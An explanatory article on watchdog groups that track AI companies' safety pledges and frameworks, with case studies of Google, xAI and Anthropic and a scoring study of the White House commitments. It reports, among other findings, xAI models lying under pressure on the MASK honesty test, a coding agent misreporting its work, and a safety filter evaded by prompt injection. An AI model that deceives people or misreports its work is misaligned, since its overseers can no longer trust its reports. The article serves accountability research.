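# Watchdog organisations that monitor AI companies' safety commitments: methods, influence and limits

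## What AI companies promise about safety, and who checks

An AI watchdog is an organisation outside companies and government that monitors how AI companies behave and publishes what it finds. It has no legal power to compel answers. The few nonprofits and academics who do this work mostly check safety commitments, which are a company's public promises about how it will develop, test, release or secure its AI models. The leading developers have made many such promises since 2023, and most of these promises are still voluntary. A company that breaks one usually faces no penalty beyond the embarrassment, lost business or political trouble that follows if people find out.

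AI companies have made safety promises in a set of pledges to the US government, an international pledge at a summit in Seoul, and their own written safety policies.

### The White House commitments

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the seven companies that signed up in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names the eight that followed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, as Ayyub and Shakil (2024) reported in *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*.

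The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. Companies would:

- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
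- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish a report on each significant new model, with its safety tests and limitations
- prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a report with its new model (companies now call this a system card, or sometimes a model card), but hardly anyone outside the company can see who has access to the weights. The promise to prioritise research on societal risks is so broad that it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly break it.

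The July text also limits its promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a strict reading, a company could release a major new model slightly weaker than its best rival's, and none of these promises would apply. The September text, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares each new model with the signing company's own best one. That wording suits firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which were not building the most powerful models and which the July wording would rarely have covered. In both texts, companies intend the promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, but neither text specifies which regulations would count.

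### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained a more demanding promise at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection, Cohere and IBM. The other seven were xAI, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

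Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's own written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Each framework had to set thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the company must apply a stated safeguard or stop. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the companies promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

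Signatories may change their approach, but they must say so publicly and give reasons. They must also explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing whether the company follows its own framework. However, a company may withhold details that it judges would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

Ben Garfinkel, director of the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, said at the time that he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The commitments could only do this if somebody read the frameworks and compared them with what the companies did.

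### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The idea came from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. All twelve had joined the Seoul commitments, ten of them at the summit and Nvidia and Magic the following February. That leaves eight of the twenty signatories missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. (A more generous reader might accept other documents that METR left out.)

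The typical framework is a set of if-then rules. OpenAI, for example, tests whether a new model can give a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. If it can, the model has reached the threshold that OpenAI labels "High", and the company's *Preparedness Framework* forbids release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

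Company staff make most of the judgements in this process. They design the test, run it, and decide whether the result crosses the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The company can also change its list of dangers. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

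The frameworks also differ in content, despite their shared vocabulary. By METR's count, all twelve include some safeguards on release, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight state conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI have no such conditions, although the commitments they signed in Seoul included halting development.

A pause pledge is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. It may be the most expensive promise a company can make, because rivals carry on in the meantime. Anthropic's was the best known. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe how the older policy set required safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pause without them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy, and blamed heightened competition and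 the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company can do that without a pledge.

People who followed Anthropic closely disagreed about how firm its old pledge had been. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, one reader recalled that nearly every Anthropic employee they had spoken to called the pledge an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Such arguments are a large part of a watchdog's work, because it can rarely show that a company has broken a promise if nobody has established what the promise meant.

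### Which promises have become law

Four sets of rules now turn parts of these promises into duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, so a company that departs from its own framework can break the law. New York's RAISE Act will also require developers to publish and follow a framework from January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act, must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

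The companies still write most of the content. Some have also written a separate document for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code, while keeping its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic had done something similar shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that Anthropic's legal document is much thinner than its voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. If she is right, an auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had complied and still tell the public very little. She attributes the opposing argument to the policy writer Dean Ball, that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good standards into law, so a law that leaves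 the content open may be better. Much of what companies have promised is still not covered by law.

The US federal government has kept collecting voluntary pledges. In August 2026 it agreed a framework under which it can review companies' most advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports on the framework and, as the title indicates, outsiders have no public text to check conduct against. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside assessment and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. The companies have since agreed that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards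 in place a month later, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In early December several developers also agreed to ten principles drafted by a British foundation, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### What counts as a watchdog

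A regulator has powers that a watchdog lacks. If a company breaches SB 53, a watchdog can write to California's attorney general, who can go to court and seek a fine.

A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests models or investigates incidents with access granted by the company. It sees things that a watchdog cannot, but usually on terms the company has agreed to. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that the evaluator may accept a scope so narrow that the main risks fall outside it, or may judge controls that it helped to design. She also points out that the September accord does not define who qualifies as an independent assessor. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from strict rules on who may carry them out, but her objection still seems sound. A watchdog owes the company nothing, but has to work largely from public documents, leaks and court filings.

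Political campaign groups try to win elections or pass bills, and any research they publish is meant to help them do so. Leading the Future, a fund that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry, has spent tens of millions of dollars against candidates who favour stricter rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised it $50 million, but he is reportedly withdrawing his support (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*).

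Journalists use the word "watchdog" loosely. British newspapers routinely apply it to regulators, and American ones to almost any critical nonprofit. Several of the organisations below also lobby or campaign, so the definition is better for identifying an activity than for classifying organisations. METR is also hard to classify, because it evaluates models with companies' cooperation and publishes the comparison of frameworks used above.

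### The main organisations

**The Midas Project** comes closest to a pure example, though it began in June 2024 as a campaign group. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, came from animal advocacy. It now describes itself as a "watchdog nonprofit" and runs Watchtower, a public log of changes to companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. It also runs a tracker for the Seoul commitments and a publication, Model Republic, which published Gallagher's article. It was active in September 2026, when Forlini (2026) covered its newest allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

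**The Tech Oversight Project**, a Washington advocacy group started in 2022, first concentrated on the market power of the large technology companies. Its main contribution to monitoring AI companies is *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documents about OpenAI's governance that it published with the Midas Project in 2025.

**The Future of Life Institute** was founded in 2014 and is the oldest and by far the largest of these organisations. Many people know it for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Since December 2024 it has published the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades the leading companies.

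**SaferAI**, a French nonprofit founded in 2023, rates how well companies manage risk. **AI Lab Watch** is a scorecard that researcher Zach Stein-Perlman built alone and launched in 2024, so it stays current only as long as he keeps working on it. Academic groups, several with members at Stanford University, also score companies on their transparency and on whether they have kept the White House commitments.

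**Encode** began in 2020 as a youth movement and had three full-time staff in late 2025. It is mainly an advocacy group for AI legislation, as Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes it, but it has also scrutinised OpenAI's conduct and corporate structure. It was still active in April 2026, when Model Republic reported that its general counsel had received a suspicious press enquiry about a Tennessee AI bill. **The AI Whistleblower Initiative**, founded in 2024 as OAISIS, helps employees of AI companies raise concerns and presses the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its work matters to the other watchdogs because much of the conduct they want to check is visible only to employees.

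### From promise to changed behaviour

A watchdog cannot order a company to do anything, so its influence depends on others who can. After a company makes a promise, the watchdog gathers evidence of what the company did and publishes a finding. The finding must then reach someone who can act against the company, such as a regulator, an investor, a large customer or the company's own staff, and the company must change its behaviour to avoid that action.

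The allegation that Forlini covered fits this pattern. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of "loss of control", the danger that people can no longer direct or stop a model. The Midas Project looked for those assessments when new models came out, concluded that OpenAI had not published them, and said so publicly. Because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, the finding was of obvious interest to California's government. The Midas Project cannot control whether the government acts or whether OpenAI then changes its behaviour.

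Watchdogs can't check a company's safety promises if it hasn't made any. The Midas Project's first campaign targeted Cognition, a startup whose coding agent, Devin, writes and runs software on its own. Cognition had published no safety policy, so the campaign had to demand one. In its launch post, the Midas Project presented the campaign as a remedy for a market failure, in which consumers worry about AI but can't easily act on that worry when they choose products. By contrast, it said, animal welfare groups had got most large US food companies to promise cage-free eggs by connecting the product with something customers already disliked.

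Readers of the post raised two good objections. One asked why the campaign had picked a company that builds on other firms' models, when the larger risks probably lie with the developers who train them. Johnston largely agreed about the relative risks, but said that winning against a larger company takes more resources, and that Cognition was too small to ignore the campaign. Another reader doubted that the campaign should target public image, arguing that food companies fear their customers, while an AI company that sells to other businesses is likely to care more about losing staff to competitors and about new regulation. Johnston replied that animal campaigners had done well against catering firms, which also sell to institutions rather than the public, though he accepted the advice about reaching employees.

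The hardest thing to establish is whether a watchdog caused a company to change. If a company publishes a missing report a week after a watchdog complains, it may have given in, or it may have already planned to publish that week. Crediting the watchdog requires some idea of what the company would have done otherwise, and the people who know that usually work for the company.

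## How watchdogs track changes to safety policies and find breaches

Watchdogs rely heavily on two public records to check companies against their own policies: the Midas Project's Watchtower log and a page on AI Lab Watch that collects the companies' commitments. Stein-Perlman announced that page in *AI Lab Watch* on 29 May 2024 and asked readers to tell him about commitments he had missed. He keeps the page separate from his scorecard.

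*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post about the Seoul pledges, complained at the time that people paid almost no attention to what companies' safety policies said or whether companies followed them. Discussion rarely went further than noting which companies had a policy.

### From an archived policy to a published finding

Watchdogs need to keep copies of safety policies because companies revise them often, and each model release has to be judged against the version in force that day. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Anthropic put the document it wrote for SB 53 on a web portal that made downloading difficult. Software can automate some of this work. Open Terms Archive, a project that records the terms of online services, has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025, though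 it focuses on the rules for using products rather than on safety frameworks.

A watchdog with dated copies of two versions of a safety policy can compare them line by line. It shouldn't rely on the company's own list of changes, which may be incomplete. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, OpenAI removed a provision from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 without mentioning the removal in the changelog.

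The watchdog then looks for promises it can test, ideally ones with a date or a number. In a draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months". Dataconomy reported that The Midas Project put the deadline at 10 May and announced when xAI missed it. The finished version came out on 20 August. It lists four kinds of information that xAI "may publish", including a survey of its employees' views on AI progress, so xAI could publish none of it without breaking a promise.

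When a company releases a model, the watchdog compares the company's promises with the announcement and the system card. The main weakness of this method is that the company produced the evidence. In November 2025, xAI disclosed a mistake in its earlier cards about a test of whether its models refuse harmful requests. The test was meant to cover six languages, but xAI had run only the English prompts, which readers could not have known from the cards.

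A careful watchdog asks the company for an explanation before publishing. This lets the company correct an error and puts a new statement on record that the watchdog can check later. In the first case below, the company's reply was the most damaging evidence against it.

### Google and the Deep Think upgrade

On 12 February 2026 Google released a major upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models reason more before they answer. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, gave a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and did not mention safety tests. A technical note, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, described benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, code and physics.

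In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind promised to assess the risks of each new frontier model before its first release. It also promised to repeat the assessment for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", because such changes may undermine the original reasons for thinking the risks acceptable.

The increase looked enormous, because Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had scored 31.1% on the same puzzles. That comparison is a little unfair, since the upgraded model reasons for longer. But a week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ordinary successor to Gemini 3 Pro, and it scored 77.1%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from a better underlying model, and it is hard to see how a gain that large could be immaterial.

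The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson said Google had also run further safety tests, and that these showed the model "was safe to launch".

Google's later statements contradict the first of these answers. In its release post the following week, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google credited the new model with the Deep Think results, calling it "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* also uses that name for the February system. The spokesperson may have been thinking of the model's origins, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". But the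 Midas Project had asked about safety evaluations, and for that purpose a much stronger model is a different model, even if it is based on an earlier one.

The same card reports a full evaluation under the framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode", in which the model reached none of Google's critical capability levels, the company's name for thresholds. But its average score on a set of AI research tasks, measured against human experts, rose from 1.04 to 1.27. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. Those three measure situational awareness, a model's ability to work out facts about its own deployment. Google gave no dates for any of these tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it ran them before 12 February or in the week after.

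The public evidence does not show that Google broke its framework. The framework commits Google to conduct an assessment but not to publish it. Its disclosure section covers only models that pose an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and even then Google only "aims" to share information with governments. If Google tested the upgrade before launch, as its spokesperson said, it did what it had promised, although it kept the results from the public for a week.

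The White House commitments provide a better argument for publication. In 2023, Google promised to publish a report, including safety tests, on each significant new model more powerful than the industry frontier. Its own table puts the February system 16 points ahead of Anthropic's best model on ARC-AGI-2. But one test doesn't establish that a model is more powerful overall, and Google could reply that SB 53 had by then replaced the promise. Google's past practice also supports publication. It published a separate card for the previous generation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* noted that Google held back the first Gemini 3 Deep Think for safety testing in November 2025.

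The Midas Project therefore has good evidence that Google gave a wrong answer about which model people were using, but much weaker evidence that Google broke a rule. Google issued version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new text, says it is clearer about when and how the company reassesses new model versions.

### xAI and the lying test

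xAI's case involves a number, which makes it simpler. In the framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of release that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. The tester records the model's answer in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie, then asks what it believes in a separate scenario without that pressure. The model has lied if its beliefs are consistent and its first answer explicitly contradicts them. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model lies. Evasive answers don't count as lies, nor do answers on subjects where the model has no consistent belief. A model could therefore evade many questions and still score well, so a limit of one lie in two questions is very lenient.

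Six days later, xAI exceeded that limit. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. AI Lab Watch pointed this out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The Information covered the story in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, around the time California's governor signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman told the reporter that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly".

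xAI didn't reply to AI Lab Watch, so its defence has to come from the card. Gallagher summarises that defence as a claim that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model, but xAI did not mention the threshold at all. It wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". Elsewhere in the same card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the MASK test in the first place. Gallagher adds that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do. That seems right­, because an agent that misreports its work can do damage before anyone reads the code.

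xAI had a better defence available. Its framework also allows that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A lawyer could fit a coding model under that clause. But xAI did not invoke it or explain what the benefits were, and if the company can apply the clause after the fact without telling anyone, the limit means nothing. This is the strongest finding of the three cases. Both the limit and the result come from xAI's own documents, published less than a week apart.

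The watchdogs' next claim about xAI contains an error. Gallagher writes that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had "an honesty rate of 49%", which she describes as slightly under xAI's limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives 49% as the dishonesty rate. An honesty rate of 49% would mean a dishonesty rate of 51%, and so a second breach. The model passed, but by less than the margin of error, which is about three percentage points either way if the 1,000 questions are treated as a sample. According to the card, the model also lied more often than its predecessor, Grok 4.

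| Model | Card published | MASK dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1, without extended reasoning | November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test |
| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | April 2026 | not reported |

The April 2026 figures are harder to use. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement on "a modified version" of MASK but does not describe the modification. It compares the new 27% with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure xAI had published for the original test. If xAI reused the old figure, the comparison mixes two different tests. xAI reported no result for the version of Grok 4.20 in which several agents work together, explaining that MASK interferes with the agents' instructions. That may well be true,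 but it meant outsiders could not check whether a product xAI was releasing met the rule.

xAI (2025) kept both the MASK limit and the clause about benefits in the framework it wrote for SB 53 in December. xAI (2026) then removed the limit in the framework that took effect on 30 June. The new framework contains no numerical thresholds, so watchdogs can no longer do the simple check of comparing a model's MASK score with the company's own limit.

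### Anthropic and the pause pledge

Anthropic did its rewriting in public, when it dropped the pause pledge from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates it to 19 December and calls Anthropic the first major AI company to publish such a plan. Anthropic said the framework covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It said the document set capability tiers for each and explained its approach to safeguards, and that much of this had evolved from what it had done for years under the older policy.

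If Gallagher is right that this document binds Anthropic to very little, the company could drop the pause pledge without changing anything California can enforce. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic planned this, since the law took effect on 1 January and every large developer had to publish something by then. But Anthropic did not have to write two documents. The commentary on Google's version 3.1 points out that Google has no separate compliance framework and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need one either.

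Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended version 3.0 by telling TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". His colleague Holden Karnofsky gave another reason. The old policy, he wrote, created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic's staff found that a model had crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to stop while its rivals carried on. A great deal of money therefore depended on every borderline test result. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

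Although his account comes from inside the company, it deserves some weight because it is not very flattering. He admits that a strict promise can distort the testing it depends on. His account also suggests that outsiders were right to worry. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the cost.

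Others saw the decision as less principled. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was open for business. She thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark*, The Midas Project argued in July 2025 that the old policy's thresholds were implausibly high, its language was unclear and last-minute changes had weakened it. The following year Gallagher called the same policy the strongest safety commitment that any frontier company had made. The policy could have had these flaws and still been stronger than other companies' commitments.

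Nobody disputes that Anthropic weakened the policy, but it is much less clear whether it broke a promise. Anthropic explained the change in public, as the Seoul commitments require. It could also still honour its Seoul promise to halt when it can't keep risks below a threshold. But outsiders can no longer use Anthropic's own pledge to tell when to expect a pause.

### What tracking can prove

Breaking a rule, reading it narrowly and rewriting it are different failures, and tracking is not equally good at exposing them.

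Rewriting a policy is the easiest to prove, because watchdogs can compare two dated copies. But they can't tell from the copies whether the company behaves differently. Anthropic might still pause when its old policy would have required it to, or it might never have paused under the old policy either.

To prove that a company broke a rule, a watchdog needs a definite limit, a published result on the wrong side of it and no exception that plausibly covers the release. The Grok Code Fast 1 case met the first two conditions and nearly met the third. Such cases will probably stay rare, because they depend on a company publishing evidence against itself. xAI could have left the MASK result out of the model card, in which case AI Lab Watch would have had nothing to report.

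When a company reads its commitment narrowly, a watchdog can show that the reading fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of the words, but not that it is wrong, because nobody has the job of deciding that before a model ships. Google's reply about Deep Think relied partly on a narrow reading. So did OpenAI's defence of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the company called the wording of its own framework ambiguous.

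Some breaches don't show up in public documents. If Google had tested the Deep Think upgrade only after releasing it, the model card would look the same as it does now.

### Whether vague promises are worth tracking

A sceptic could still think tracking is a poor use of time because most commitments are too vague to break. There is plenty of evidence that they are too vague. For example, xAI's nine-page framework of August 2025 sets only two numerical limits on release.

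Even those numbers leave room for argument. Besides the MASK rule, xAI promised that its systems would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In the Grok 4.1 card it reported that its filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, which is comfortably inside the limit. When the testers added a prompt injection, text designed to trick the system, the filter missed 20%. The framework doesn't specify whether the limit covers questions asked in this way. (A miss by the filter is not quite the same as an answer, either, since the model behind it may still refuse.)

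The sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow, because a vague policy can still contain a few firm promises. Within a year, watchdogs found that xAI had broken two of its own, the deadline and the MASK limit. Researchers can also make loose pledges more testable by spelling out what would count as keeping them. Wang, Huang and colleagues did this with a detailed scoring rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Finding a gap is also useful in itself, since anyone drafting a law would want to know that Google's framework required it to assess the Deep Think upgrade but not to publish the assessment.

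The promises that are easiest to check may not be the ones that matter most. Stein-Perlman, who caught xAI exceeding its MASK limit, also argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has "almost nothing to do with" the danger of a model catastrophically pursuing the wrong goals. A company could keep every promise in a weak policy and still release a dangerous model. A record of compliance is therefore a poor guide to how safe a company is, and a watchdog that publishes one should also judge the quality of the policy.

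### Whether exposure teaches companies to promise less

More seriously, tracking may punish the wrong companies. A company that breaks two of its ten specific promises gets two bad headlines, although it has done more than a company that made no promises and got no headlines. Companies may respond by keeping their policies short and vague.

xAI's history fits this worry. It published a clear number, watchdogs embarrassed it with that number, and the number is now gone. But the timing is not what one would expect if embarrassment were the main cause. xAI kept the limit in December 2025, after the bad publicity, and removed it ten months after the breach, when its latest reported result was well inside it. The law offers another explanation. Since January 2026 a California developer that departs from its own framework has risked a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives any company's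 lawyers a reason to take numbers out. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause pledge had to do with competitors rather than critics. So the worry is plausible, and these cases neither confirm it nor rule it out.

Watchdogs can reduce the problem by changing how they present their findings. A table could list what every company ought to do and mark each company as having promised nothing, promised without delivering, or delivered. A company would then gain nothing by making no promises. Stein-Perlman moved in this direction when he launched the commitments page, listing worthwhile promises that no company had yet made.

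Legislators can require specific promises, but even the EU code, which demands measurable risk tiers, has not guaranteed that companies will make them. xAI cites the code in its June 2026 framework and refers to "risk tiers" and "safety margins", but it publishes no figures for either, so outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed one.

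## How compliance with a public pledge is scored

Companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Anyone checking whether a company has kept that promise must first decide what an empowered team is and what would prove that a company has one. Scoring a pledge requires many such decisions, and each can raise or lower a company's result.

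Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They published every decision with a reason and, where they found one, a source, so readers can find faults in the scoring that they could not see in most ratings.

### From eight promises to 480 decisions

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, which are specific yes-or-no questions taken from the wording of the pledge. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, making 480 decisions in total. For example, a company earned a point if it publicly identified a trust and safety team and its documents indicated that the team had enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned this point.

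The researchers counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, policies, research papers and system cards. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. After collecting the main documents by hand, they ran a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what each company had done on each indicator, and read the pages it linked to. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

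Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 pairs. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four authors discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. They call the 75.6% rate substantial agreement, which seems generous. Slightly more than half of the final scores are ones, so two people guessing at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. The scorers' rate is roughly halfway between that and perfect agreement. They attribute the disagreements to vague wording in the pledges and uneven detail in companies' documents, and they sharpened their criteria as disagreements came up.

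Wang and colleagues describe no stage at which companies could see their scores and object. Journalists at MIT Technology Review put similar questions to the first seven signatories in 2024, and six replied. Such replies might have settled some of the disputed points, although a company can easily give an assurance instead of evidence. Wang and colleagues argue that their method is fair because companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish.

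### The results

A company's score is its number of points divided by 30. OpenAI earned 25 points, which gives 83.3%, and Apple earned 4, which gives 13.3%. Together the companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53.3%. The averages for the separate commitments vary much more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
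| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

Wang and colleagues report two sets of figures for the study's best-known finding, which concerns protecting model weights (the last row). The average score is 17% in their abstract, with 11 companies scoring zero, but 22.9% in their detailed table, with 10 companies scoring zero.

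Palantir accounts for the whole difference. The researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models, so in the table they gave it all three points by default. The companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points (16.7%) without those three, and 11 (22.9%) with them. Palantir's score on protecting model weights is therefore either the best of any company or one of the worst, depending on how the scorers treat a question that doesn't apply to it. Leaving Palantir out of the average would have been better, and would have given 8 of 45, or about 18%.

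The same rule explains much of the high score for marking AI-generated content. Eight of the 16 companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images, but each got all four points. Those 32 points are an eighth of all the points the 16 companies earned. Half of Palantir's 14 points came from defaults of one kind or the other. Apple, which did have models that produced audio or images, got no points because the researchers found no evidence that it marked their output.

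### Undisclosed and undone

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence good enough to earn the point, so a company that kept its promise can get the same score as one that did nothing. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got a zero for internal red-teaming because nothing showed that the exercises covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

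The difference matters most for model weights. The study does not show that 11 companies leave their weights unprotected, since they may have excellent security and prefer not to publish details that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could weaken security, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose something too.

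Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, includes a promise to tell the public anything, and it accounts for 7 of the 30 indicators. On the other 23, a company could do what it promised without disclosing it and score nothing. To earn the point for sharing information with governments, a company needed public evidence that it had shared non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, through their published agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

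A zero for public reporting is much closer to proof of a broken promise, because publishing is what the company promised to do. Only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. The other 11 scored zero, the same number as for model weights, but these zeros seem more serious. Even so, some of them depend on a strict criterion. Nvidia, for example, had published safety results, but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. A company could also argue that its model was not powerful enough for the pledge to cover.

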